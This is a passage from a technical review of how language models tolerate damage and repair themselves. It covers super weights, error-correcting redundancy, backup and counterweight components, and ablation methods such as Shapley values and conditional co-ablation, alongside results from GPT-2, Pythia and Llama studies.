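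*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) independently reports a similar effect of longer training. The more text an ordinary language model had trained on, the more its predictions worsened when random noise of a fixed size was added to its weights. Past a certain point, this growing sensitivity outweighed the benefit of extra training, and the noisy model became worse overall. Ordinary training can thus make a network better at its task while making it less tolerant of damage.

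Making a model larger does not reliably solve the problem either. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) injected hardware faults into ordinary models while they were running. On two language tasks, larger Llama 3.2 models were more reliable than smaller ones, but larger GPT-2 and Qwen3 models were less reliable. On harder reasoning tasks, most of the larger models lost more accuracy. The recovery seen in larger fault-hardened models therefore probably depends on training with faults. Self-repair, covered in a later section, also tends to weaken in larger ordinary models.

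### Super weights

McCourt and colleagues suggest that fault-blind models break because a few of their weights are indispensable. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found such weights in several widely used models, with at most six in each. The table shows the results for Llama-7B, which has one. *Perplexity* measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, and a perplexity of 6 is equivalent to choosing among six equally likely words.

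| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven or more tasks | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70% | 5.7 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69% | 6.1 |
| Super weight set to zero, its main activation restored | 50% | 721 |

The super weight is in the output matrix of an early MLP layer. It helps produce one enormous activation, which stays in the residual stream at the same position and strength for every input. Without the super weight, the model strongly favours common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81%, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9%. Restoring the enormous activation recovers less than half of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the model in other ways.

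If we treat each weight as one symbol of a code, a model that fails when it loses a single "super weight" has a minimum distance of 1, even if it can lose thousands of other weights. Random damage would usually miss the super weight, as would most ablations, so a model can look highly redundant in experiments that remove typical components and still have a single point of failure.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models by deleting weights at the positions Yu and colleagues had listed. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from about 10 to 42,000. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell only from 73% to 60%, since a badly damaged model can still rank four answers. Deleting weights in five other models had no measurable effect, but the researchers chose those weights by size alone. Yu and colleagues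 look for unusually large activations entering and leaving the matrix, so the simpler method may have missed super weights in these five models.

Some architectures may avoid the problem. *Mixture-of-experts* models contain many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, deleted candidate super weights from several such models. All could still write coherent text except Qwen3-MoE, which began to repeat symbols. Wesel suspects that its training allowed experts to specialise more, leaving fewer copies of the information each one stores, but did not test this.

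It's less clear that super weights explain why longer training makes fault-blind models more fragile. McCourt and colleagues write that the number of such outsized features grows during training, citing *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025). That study measured the ratio of the largest activation to the median, not the number of large activations. The ratio kept growing in the middle layers, but in the first and last few layers it peaked early and then declined. It was also much smaller in small models, reaching 83 in one with 14 million parameters compared with 3,200 in one with 12 billion. The fault-blind models had only 50 million parameters, so they may not have had super weights of the kind found in Llama-7B.

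Super weights would also concentrate their damage in a small share of texts. With six of them in separate blocks and a fault rate of 1%, at least one would drop out on about 6% of texts. Faults in the many weights that multiply an enormous activation might cause more frequent harm. The capacity measurements average each prediction over 1,000 fault patterns, so they can't distinguish rare, severe failures from slight damage on every text. Deleting or protecting the suspected weights in the fault-blind models would be a more direct test.

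These results make it unlikely that ordinary language models are protected by a good code across all their weights. They could still have local redundancy, such as several attention heads that supply the same information. A network can survive the removal of one head much more easily than faults in every layer at once, because the rest of the network is intact and can compensate.

### Why training might favour protection

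Engineers can impose an error-correcting code on a network. In *Repair Brain Damage*, Lu, Cho and colleagues (2026) constrain the weights to satisfy a set of linear equations, which a separate decoder then uses to find and correct errors. A network can also learn its own protection, but only if something in training favors redundant solutions.

The most direct reason is *dropout*, a common method that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, normally only during training. The faults in McCourt and colleagues' experiment are a form of *DropConnect*, which removes connections instead of neurons, but they continue when the model is in use. Both methods minimise the average loss over many damaged versions of the network, so they directly reward tolerance for damage.

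A small calculation shows what kind of redundancy this favours. Suppose several neurons each hold the value 1, and a read-out adds them with weights wᵢ that sum to 1. Dropout removes each neuron with probability p and scales up the survivors to keep the average correct. The mean squared error of the read-out is then

p/(1 − p) × (w₁² + w₂² + …).

If each neuron is deleted with probability p = 0.1, reading a single neuron gives an error of 0.11, while reading ten copies with equal weight gives 0.011. Training therefore pushes the read-out to use all the copies, which is a repetition code. This fits the steeper spectra that Marshall and Kirchner found in networks trained with random deletions. A more efficient code would help only if neurons were scarce, because each extra copy would then take up a neuron that another feature could use.

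Random faults can also lead to codes without gradient training. *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity* (McCourt, Fiete and Chuang, 2023) simulated the evolution of small networks of on-off nodes. A typical network had eight nodes, each updated based on the states of up to three others. At every step, each node had roughly a 1% chance of flipping. The networks received two bits as input and had to report some steps later whether both were on. Those that made fewer mistakes survived and produced mutated offspring.

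Across this task and a similar one, more than 80% of 150 populations that started from random networks evolved an error rate below that of a single node. Most produced networks that settled into one of two states, one for yes and one for no, that differed in nearly every node. One example network returned to the correct state within a step or two after a random flip.

Two eight-bit codewords that differ in every position form a repetition code with some bits inverted. When the networks had to store two outputs, they evolved a separate group of nodes for each. Adding more groups would keep the rate constant, but each group could still correct only a fixed number of errors, so as the network grew, it would be guaranteed to correct errors in a smaller share of its nodes. These small networks are therefore evidence that noise leads to error correction, but not that it leads to good codes.

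McCourt and colleagues argue that error correction also makes further evolution easier. Most mutations ruined a network without a code, even when it was tested without noise, but only a small percentage ruined a network with one. Networks with codes were about as likely to survive three mutations in a row as the others were to survive one, so they could accumulate harmless mutations and reach better solutions that the others could not. Noise was necessary to start this process, because without it a first, weak code brought no advantage. The researchers regard their fault-hardened language models as large-scale evidence for the same principle, though those models were directly rewarded for tolerating faults, which could explain the results on its own.

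Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, suggests why networks might learn to protect themselves even without faulty hardware. In Bayesian learning, a solution gains probability if many slightly different parameter settings work almost as well. *Simple versus Short* applies this to a computer program that may misread one of its own symbols with a small probability x. The probability of a wrong output is roughly proportional to x if a single misreading spoils the output, and to x² if the program can recover from one misreading but not two.

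Ignoring constants, x must be below 0.0001 in the first program to keep the output error below one in ten thousand, but only below 0.01 in the second. The range of acceptable settings for that symbol is therefore a hundred times as wide in the second program. Of two programs with the same length and accuracy, Bayesian learning would then favour the one that corrects its errors.

It is unknown whether the gradient training of neural networks has the same preference. Ordinary models become more sensitive to weight noise, which suggests that other effects of training can outweigh any such preference. *Simple versus Short* proposes backup heads as one place to look for it in transformers. These are attention heads that become more important when another head is removed.

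## Why removing one component at a time can mislead

When researchers write that an ablation underestimates a component, they can mean three different things.

- **Smaller than the direct effect.** The output changes by less than the component adds to it along the direct path. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, expected the reverse, because an ablation can also disrupt the layers that follow. But in a language model with 7 billion parameters, the direct effect was larger for most layers and prompts.
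- **Smaller than its share in a joint removal.** Removing several components together does more damage than the separate removals add up to.
- **Smaller than the information it carries.** A decoder could read far more from the component than the network loses without it.

A component can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others, as some very small networks show.

### Five arrangements

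In each example, damage means how far the output falls.

Suppose ten neurons each hold a copy of the value 1, and the output is their average, with a deleted neuron counting as 0. Each deletion lowers the output by 0.1, which equals the neuron's direct effect and a tenth of the damage from deleting all ten. This drop is small only relative to the information in the neuron, which holds the whole value.

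**Copies behind a threshold.** The same ten neurons feed a unit that outputs 1 if their average is above 0.45 and 0 otherwise. After five deletions the average is 0.5 and the output is still 1. The sixth deletion lowers the average to 0.4, and the output drops to 0. A researcher who deleted each neuron on its own would see no change in the output.

In a simple parity code, three neurons hold a, b and a + b, and a later layer needs both a and b. If the values are 3, 5 and 8, any two of them determine the third, so a and b can both be recovered after one deletion but not after two. Copying would need four neurons for the same protection. As with any erasure, though, recovery requires identifying the missing neuron, because the values 0, 5 and 8 could come from a fault in any of the three.

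Suppose component B is a backup for component A. A supplies a signal of 1, and B supplies a signal, of 0.4, only when A is inactive. Removing A lowers the total signal by 0.6, removing B alone doesn't change it, and removing both lowers it by 1.

Removing a component can understate its direct effect even when no other component duplicates it. Suppose component A supplies 1 to the output and component C subtracts 40% of whatever A supplies, so the intact output is 0.6. Removing A also leaves C with nothing to subtract, so the output falls to 0. That is a drop of 0.6, although A's direct effect is 1. Removing C alone raises the output by 0.4.

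| Arrangement | Damage from single removals | Sum of these | Damage from removing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten averaged copies | 0.1 each | 1 | 1 |
| Ten copies behind a threshold | 0 each | 0 | 1 |
| Parity code (damage is 1 if a or b is lost) | 0 each | 0 | 1 |
| Component and backup | 0.6 and 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Component and counterweight | 0.6 and −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Except for the averaged copies, removing the components together does more damage than the single removals added up. The opposite happens in a chain, where one component passes its result to another. Removing either one stops the signal, so the damage from the single removals adds up to 2, while the damage from removing both is 1. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports this kind of overlap for *induction heads*, attention heads that help a model continue repeated text. In four models, the damage from removing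 five of these heads plus the damage from removing the rest of their group was much larger than the damage from removing the whole group at once.

Removing more components can even do less damage. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ablated attention heads in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Ablating the 26 heads that earlier research had linked to this task lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one by 4.75 points, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads added 1.44 points to the lead when the 26 were intact, but pushed the model towards the wrong name when the 26 were ablated.

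### Telling a backup from a counterweight

The backup and the counterweight are easy to confuse. In both examples, A has a direct effect of 1 and a total effect of 0.6, and removing both components does 0.4 more damage than the two single removals added together. Neither measurements on A nor the size of this excess can distinguish the two cases. They differ in the other component's own effect before and after A is removed.

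| | Effect with A present | Effect with A removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup B | 0 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| Counterweight C | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |

The signed change is the same, but the backup's effect grows in size and the counterweight's shrinks. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) use this difference in size to search for backups. They measure the squared size of a component's effect on the model's predictions after removing a chosen set of primary components, then subtract the same measurement for the intact model. For the single output here, this score is +0.16 for the backup and −0.16 for the counterweight.

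Real components can be part counterweight and part backup. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the correct name's lead by 0.36 in the intact model but raises it by 0.24 once the main name-copying heads are removed. The head then acts as a backup, but its effect is smaller in magnitude than before, so a score based only on magnitude would class it with the counterweights. Reporting both effects with their signs avoids this misclassification.

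### A dormant backup looks like an irrelevant part

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups cannot be found by studying the components of an intact model one at a time. Their example has the output

q + (1 − q) × b,

where q is 1 while the primary component is present and 0 after its removal, and b is the backup's activation, which is 1. A further component, n, also has an activation of 1 but has no connection to the output.

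With the primary component in place, the output is 1 whatever the value of b. The backup and the irrelevant component have the same activation, and ablating either changes nothing. The gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the activation, is also zero for both. Any score calculated from these three measurements is therefore the same for both components. But when q is 0, the output equals b, so removing the backup reduces the output to 0.

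The proof covers only those three measurements. Someone who could read the weights would see that b has a path to the output and would not be misled. The proof also assumes that the backup is completely dormant, whereas the known backup heads in GPT-2 small already have some effect in the intact model.

Gong and colleagues' second result uses *interaction terms* to explain what removing the primary components first reveals. The interaction between two components is the damage from removing both minus the sum of the damages from removing each alone. For three components, it is the damage from removing all three minus the three single damages and the three pairwise interactions, and so on for larger groups. The damage from removing any group is the sum of its members' single damages and all the interactions among them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the same decomposition for replacing activations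 with those from another text.

In the parity code, removing any single component has an effect of 0, and each pair of components has an interaction of 1. The three pairwise interactions add up to 3, but removing all three components has a total effect of only 1, so the three-way interaction must be −2.

Suppose a researcher removes a set of primary components and then a further component u. The extra damage is the total for the larger group minus the total for the primary set. Every term that doesn't involve u cancels, which leaves u's single effect plus every interaction between u and one or more of the primary components. There are seven such interactions with three primary components and 1,023 with ten, but subtracting u's single effect from the extra damage gives their sum. Scoring the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small against three primary heads takes 284 evaluations of the model on the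 test prompts.

The researcher still has to know which components to remove first, and removing too many hides the effect again. In the parity code, removing b after a causes a loss of 1. Removing the third neuron after both causes no further loss, because the output has already failed. The third neuron's pairwise interactions with a and b, which are 1 each, and the three-way interaction of −2 add up to zero. Among the ten copies behind a threshold, removing one changes the output only if exactly five others are already gone.

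### Two rocks and one bottle

Philosophers have studied the same problem in the *counterfactual* theory of causation. In its simplest form, the theory holds that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) points out that an ablation tests for exactly this dependence and shares the theory's weaknesses.

In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at once. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by the simple test neither of them broke it. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, and the ten copies behind a threshold are an example. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, they call it *preemption*. A backup head in a network is like Billy's rock in this second case.

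Mueller considers preemption easier to investigate than overdetermination, because a researcher can ablate the components already found and see which ones become important next. With overdetermination, the researcher may have no component to start from, and testing every combination takes too long. Mueller also noted that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components cause the same effect, their contributions usually add up, as in the averaged copies, so each has a measurable effect. But researchers often keep only the components whose effect exceeds a cutoff. A cutoff of 0.15 would discard all ten averaged copies, even though together they produce the whole output.

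One way to repair the theory is to ask whether the outcome would depend on the event if some other things had been different. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define an event's *degree of responsibility* as 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. When a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, five voters have to switch before any other vote becomes decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. Each copy behind the threshold also has a responsibility of 1/6, because five others have to be removed before it matters, while a neuron in the parity code has a responsibility of 1/2.

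If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's responsibility is zero because his rock never hits the bottle. Likewise, a fully dormant backup has no responsibility for the intact network's output. A zero score from ablating the backup alone is therefore correct about what produced this output, and misleading only about what the network would do after damage.

Mueller recommends a second test, which inserts a component's activation where it would normally be absent. If either of two components is enough, removing one changes nothing, but inserting one into a run that lacks both restores the output. If two separate components are both needed, removing either has a large effect, but inserting only one has none. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two tests on GPT-2 small, removing one of the main name-copying heads lowered the score by only 0.29 points, while inserting its activation into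 a run on altered text raised it by 2.58.

The tests disagree more when the replacement text differs more from the original. When the texts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, both tests ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. When the texts differed more, the correlation fell as low as 0.10 in a larger version of GPT-2. The interactions are small when the original and replacement activations are close, because the rest of the network responds almost linearly to small changes. An ablation that changes the activations only slightly may therefore never reach a threshold.

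Using both tests would still not reveal everything, because both give zero for the copies behind the threshold and for the parity code. Inserting a single copy raises the average only to 0.1, and a single symbol of the parity code is not enough to recover a and b.

### Shapley values

The *Shapley value*, from game theory, tests a component in every possible context instead of one or two. It starts with every component removed and puts them back in a random order. The component's contribution is the change in the output at the moment it returns, and its Shapley value is the average of this change over all orders. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied it to the neurons of image networks. It is the only way to divide up a network's performance that satisfies four conditions:

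- the contributions add up to the total;
- interchangeable components receive equal shares;
- a component that never changes anything receives zero;
- when two performance measures are added, so are a component's contributions to them.

Each copy behind the threshold has a Shapley value of 0.1, because restoring it changes the output only if it is the fifth copy restored, which happens in a tenth of all orders. Each symbol of the parity code has a value of one third. Component A contributes 1 if it is restored before the backup and 0.6 if after, so its value is 0.8 and the backup's is 0.2. With a counterweight instead of a backup, A's value is still 0.8, and the counterweight's is −0.2.

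Shapley values detect components that single ablations miss, and their sign distinguishes these two partners. But a Shapley value is an average over contexts, so it doesn't show when a component matters. For example, a component that always adds 0.2 gets the same value as the backup, and the ten copies get 0.1 each with or without the threshold.

The exact calculation requires testing every subset of components. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) tested all 1,024 subsets of ten attention heads in GPT-2 small. The model's full set of 144 heads has more than 10⁴³ subsets, so researchers instead sample random orders in which to remove components. For an image network with 2,976 filters (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image), Ghorbani and Zou reduced the number of samples from around 100,000 to under 10,000 for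 most filters by concentrating on those that might be among the most important. In a larger network with 17,216 filters, removing the 20 with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 8%, while removing 20 random filters had no effect.

Another limitation is that many of the contexts are networks with most of their components missing. Ghorbani and Zou set a component's contribution to zero if the network's performance was already below a chosen level. This saves time, but it implies that those contexts provide little information. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) cites an earlier argument by Kumar and colleagues that Shapley values are hard to interpret when features depend on one another.

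Testing components in pairs does not remove the ambiguity either. Many methods give each pair a single signed score, with a positive score taken as cooperation and a negative one as redundancy. When components are put back instead of removed, the backup and the counterweight each have an interaction of −0.4 with A, so both look redundant. Aghilar and colleagues prove a related limit for an output that depends on whether an odd number of three random bits are on. Some scoring methods give every pair zero and others give each pair plus or minus 1/4, although no two of the bits carry any information about the output without the third.

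*Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) proposes three numbers for each component instead of one score for each pair. The *unique* part is the smallest contribution the component makes in any context. The *redundant* part is its contribution on its own minus that minimum, and the *synergistic* part is its largest contribution minus its contribution on its own. With the output as the measure of performance, the backup's three numbers are 0, 0.4 and 0, and the counterweight's are −0.4, 0.4 and 0. The unique part distinguishes the two, but the counterweight has a redundancy of 0.4 even though it duplicates nothing. The paper acknowledges that the definition of redundancy is ambiguous in this kind of analysis.

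### Searching with an error-correcting code

Error-correcting codes can also help find interactions. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) looks for combinations of words that jointly determine a language model's output. It assumes that only a few combinations matter and that most of these are small. An error-correcting code determines which words to hide in each run of the model. The resulting changes in the output act as a noisy message, from which the code's decoder identifies the combinations responsible. A set of 100 words has about 79 million possible combinations of up to five words, but the method needs only around 20,000 runs.

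Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the number of runs by a further factor of ten and applied the search to attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B. They switched off random sets of heads within groups of three layers and fitted a simpler model to the results. Llama stayed more accurate when they chose which heads to delete using interactions between heads than when they used each head's separate effect. Interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for more of the variation in deeper layers than in earlier ones.

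Butler and colleagues' method saves work by further assuming that important large combinations contain smaller ones that also matter. They found this pattern for words in two tasks, but the method does worse when the pattern is absent. The three random bits lack it, because their effect appears only in the full combination.

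## What responds when a component is removed: the experiments

Much of the evidence on how language models respond to damage comes from the task in the previous section. The model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave someone a drink, and it has to supply "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out which attention heads GPT-2 small uses to do this. The model gives the right name the higher score on 99.3% of such sentences. The right name's *lead*, which is its score minus the other name's, averages 3.56 points.

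### Name movers, backups and copy suppression

The model solves the task in three steps. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and three *name-mover* heads then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two *negative name-mover* heads also attend to names but lower those names' scores.

Wang and colleagues removed the name movers by replacing each one's output with its average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. This keeps the grammatical information but erases which name is right. Several other heads then began to copy "Mary". Wang and colleagues called these heads *backup name movers*, and eight are now listed.

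*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what the stronger of the two negative heads does on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict a repeat of "love". The head attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war". When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except this copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. Copy suppression improves the model's predictions overall, though it lowers the right answer's score in the names task.

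The negative heads also partly offset the removal of the name movers. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues compared how much each later head added to Mary's lead before and after they removed the three name movers. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change. The backup heads also responded, through what the paper calls a qualitatively different mechanism.

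### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a much larger model, with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated an attention layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. In one example, ablating layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more to the top answer, while most other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grows new heads.

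The late MLP layers responded too. They had been lowering the score of the most likely word, and they lowered it less after the ablation. For ablations in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

According to McGrath and colleagues, the earlier researchers suspected that dropout causes backups, because it rewards a network for working without some of its parts. But the model McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. They suggest that gradient descent might occasionally break a component during training, which would reward the same kind of robustness. Nobody has tested this.

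They also describe extreme versions of the previous section's counterweight and backup, in which ablating the main component doesn't change the output. Only the backup preserves the signal, because it fully replaces the ablated component and keeps the output at its full value, whereas the counterweight fully cancels the component, so the output is 0 both before and after the ablation.

### Normalisation and a few neurons

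In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads in several model families, using general text instead of narrow tasks. Many heads in the later layers had a smaller total effect than direct effect, so self-repair is not limited to sentences about names. But it was partial and varied greatly from word to word. For the same head, later components sometimes offset almost nothing and sometimes more than the head had contributed. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation, and they identified two sources.

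The first is the rescaling step before the read-out, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains counts for more. If only the head and this scale change, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose the right word has a score of 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss, although no other component changed its output. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation offsets 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The rescaling applies equally to every word, so it adds no information about which word is right.

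The second source is a small set of neurons in the last MLP layer. In Llama-7B, on more than 40% of the words examined, a single neuron out of 11,008 offset at least a tenth of the ablated head's direct effect. Most of these neurons had been opposing the head's output and opposed it less once the head was gone, which Rushing and Nanda call *anti-erasure*. Different neurons did this on different texts. In one smaller model, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the words.

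### Do the backups matter for the output?

A rise in a head's direct contribution doesn't prove that the head preserves the model's answer, since a later component might cancel it. Gong and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small, where the correct name led by 2.57 points on their prompts. Removing all three name movers lowered that lead by only 0.28, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

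They then removed the name movers again while holding the backups at the outputs they had produced in the intact model. The lead fell by a further 0.57 points, so the backups' response helps preserve the answer. This drop is about half of the 1.11 points by which the backups' direct contribution had risen, which suggests that other parts of the network compensated for some of the loss.

Conditional co-ablation, Gong and colleagues' method from the previous section, ranks heads by how much each head's effect grows once the name movers are removed. It placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed from the intact model. Two controls make it unlikely that the method merely detects general damage. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar harm at similar depths, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly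 worse than chance. When they fixed the normalisation at its original scale, the figure rose to 98%.

The ranking is less useful when the backups are not already known. In twelve further tests covering four groups of heads, Gong and colleagues compared each head's score with the harm done by fixing its output at the value it had in the intact model. The rank correlation was positive in eleven of the tests but averaged only 0.12 across all twelve.

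### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that later components are recruited when an earlier one is removed. An ordinary ablation only compares the model with and without the component, so it cannot show whether a later component switches on at some point or changes steadily as the signal weakens. Ahmad et al. therefore varied the strength of the signal.

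In the main task, a model judges whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs in one detail. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two neurons, called the *core*, account for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict.

The *dose* λ measures where an intervention leaves a core neuron relative to its activations on the two statements. If a is its activation on the statement shown, a′ its activation on the partner and m the midpoint between them, then setting the neuron to a value v gives

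λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a).

For example, a neuron might have an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on the paired false statement. Leaving it at 3 gives a dose of 1. Setting it to 2, which favours neither verdict, gives 0, and setting it to 1 gives −1. Zero ablation gives −2, so it pushes the model towards "false" harder than the false statement does. Mean ablation gives an average dose near 0 over a balanced set of statements, but the dose can be far from 0 on individual pairs, since even a small shift is a large dose when the two activations are nearly equal.

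At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later neuron, or a direction in a later head's output, contributed to the correct verdict. They did this by swapping in its activation from the partner statement, with the core at the mirrored dose, and recording how far the correct verdict's lead fell. They propose that the contribution follows a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ.

The constant is what the component contributes regardless of the core, and the slope γ shows how its contribution depends on the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a positive slope a relay and one with a negative slope a counterweight. Of 81 candidates, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The line for one neuron in Gemma-2-9B runs from −0.85 points in the intact model through −0.20 at a dose of 0 to +0.46 at −1. At −1 the core supports the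 wrong verdict, so the positive figure means that the neuron still opposes the core, not that it has taken over the core's job.

On this view, self-repair happens because other components were already opposing the removed component's output and stop when it is gone. The weights give this some support, since the size of a candidate's slope correlated with how closely its input weights matched the core's output direction.

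The evidence that responses are exactly linear is weaker than the count of 68 suggests, because a candidate qualified if its slope was not zero, even if a line fitted it poorly. Lines fitted at three doses explained between 65% and 91% of the variation at two intermediate doses, depending on the model. But joining the neighbouring measurements predicted those doses better, and beyond −1 the responses levelled off. The data therefore show that most of these components respond gradually. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out a component that does nothing until an ablation activates it.

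All the candidates directly raise or lower the scores of words related to truth or falsehood, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for the rest of the network.

### An exact account of the losses

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, returned to the names task with larger models. They ablated *retrieval heads*, a group selected for attending to the relevant names, and divided the result into parts:

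harm = loss − released suppression − backup response − normalisation.

The loss is what the ablated heads had contributed directly to the correct name's lead, and the harm is how far that lead fell. Released suppression is the change in what the copy-suppression heads contribute, and the backup response is the net change in what all other heads and MLP layers contribute. The last term is the remainder, so the two sides are always equal.

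In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads triggered 0.97 points of repair. The backup response contributed 0.51 points and the copy-suppression heads contributed 0.32 by subtracting less, leaving about 0.14 for normalisation. The copy-suppression heads had subtracted only 0.41 points in the intact model, so they could contribute little more this way. When the researchers ablated twenty or more heads, the backup response was at least twice as large as the contribution from reduced suppression.

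Gupta and colleagues studied the effect of size in six Pythia models, all trained on the same text in the same order. They compared how well each model recovered from a 0.5-point drop in its lead. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, ended about 0.05 points above its original lead, while the largest, with 12 billion, remained about 0.38 points below.

A second experiment used new sentences and losses of about 0.8 points. It also held the responding heads at their intact outputs, as Gong and colleagues had done. The last two columns show the harm with only the backups held, and with the copy-suppression heads held as well.

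| Pythia model | Loss | Released suppression | Backup response | Normalisation | Harm | Harm, backups held | Harm, both held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
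| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models repaired all of the damage, and the three larger ones repaired less than half. However, a component's share of the sum doesn't show how much of the repair it caused. In the 1B model, a single head supplied nearly all of the backup response, about one point. Holding that head at its intact output added only 0.10 points of harm, rather than the roughly one point its share would suggest. Holding the copy-suppression heads fixed as well raised the harm to roughly the full loss.

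The likely reason is that the two responses can replace each other. When the backup head restores the score of the right name, the copy-suppression heads keep suppressing that name. When the backup head cannot respond, they suppress it less. The sum therefore attributes the whole effect to whichever response occurred.

The 12B model shows the opposite discrepancy. Its other attention heads added only 0.07 points on balance, but holding 34 of them at their intact outputs caused a loss of 0.30 points. Large models therefore still have backups that protect the answer. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the helpful changes in these models may be spread over many heads and partly cancelled by harmful ones, but they have not tested this.

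They also hypothesize that small models may need strong suppression to correct an overshoot, which would leave them more suppression to release after damage. In the four smaller models, the right name's lead over the other name rises above its final value in the middle layers and then falls, whereas in the two largest it peaks at the output. The suppression amounts to about 1.1 points in the 410M model and 0.2 in the 12B model. However, the overshoot disappears if one compares the right name with the average word instead of the other name.

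These results come from one task, with one training run for each size. As far as anyone knows, the decline with size is specific to ordinary training, since the fault-hardened models described earlier tolerated faults better once they passed a certain size.

### Recruited or released?

Gong and colleagues describe backup components that start contributing when another component is ablated, while Ahmad and colleagues describe components that oppose another component and stop when it is ablated. Part of the conflict between these accounts comes from the word "counterweight". In the previous section, removing the partner raised a backup's contribution from 0 to 0.4 and a counterweight's from −0.4 to 0. Both changes can lie on a straight line.

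| | Line | Intact (dose 1) | Signal removed (dose 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0.4 − 0.4λ | 0 | 0.4 |
| Counterweight | −0.4λ | −0.4 | 0 |

The slopes are identical, so Ahmad and colleagues' definition classes both components as counterweights. Telling them apart also requires the constant. Judging by the published coefficients, about a fifth of the 52 components with negative slopes already supported the correct verdict in the intact model. One direction in Mistral, for instance, contributes 0.22 points toward the correct verdict in the intact model, and its contribution rises to 0.30 after the damage, at a dose of 0.

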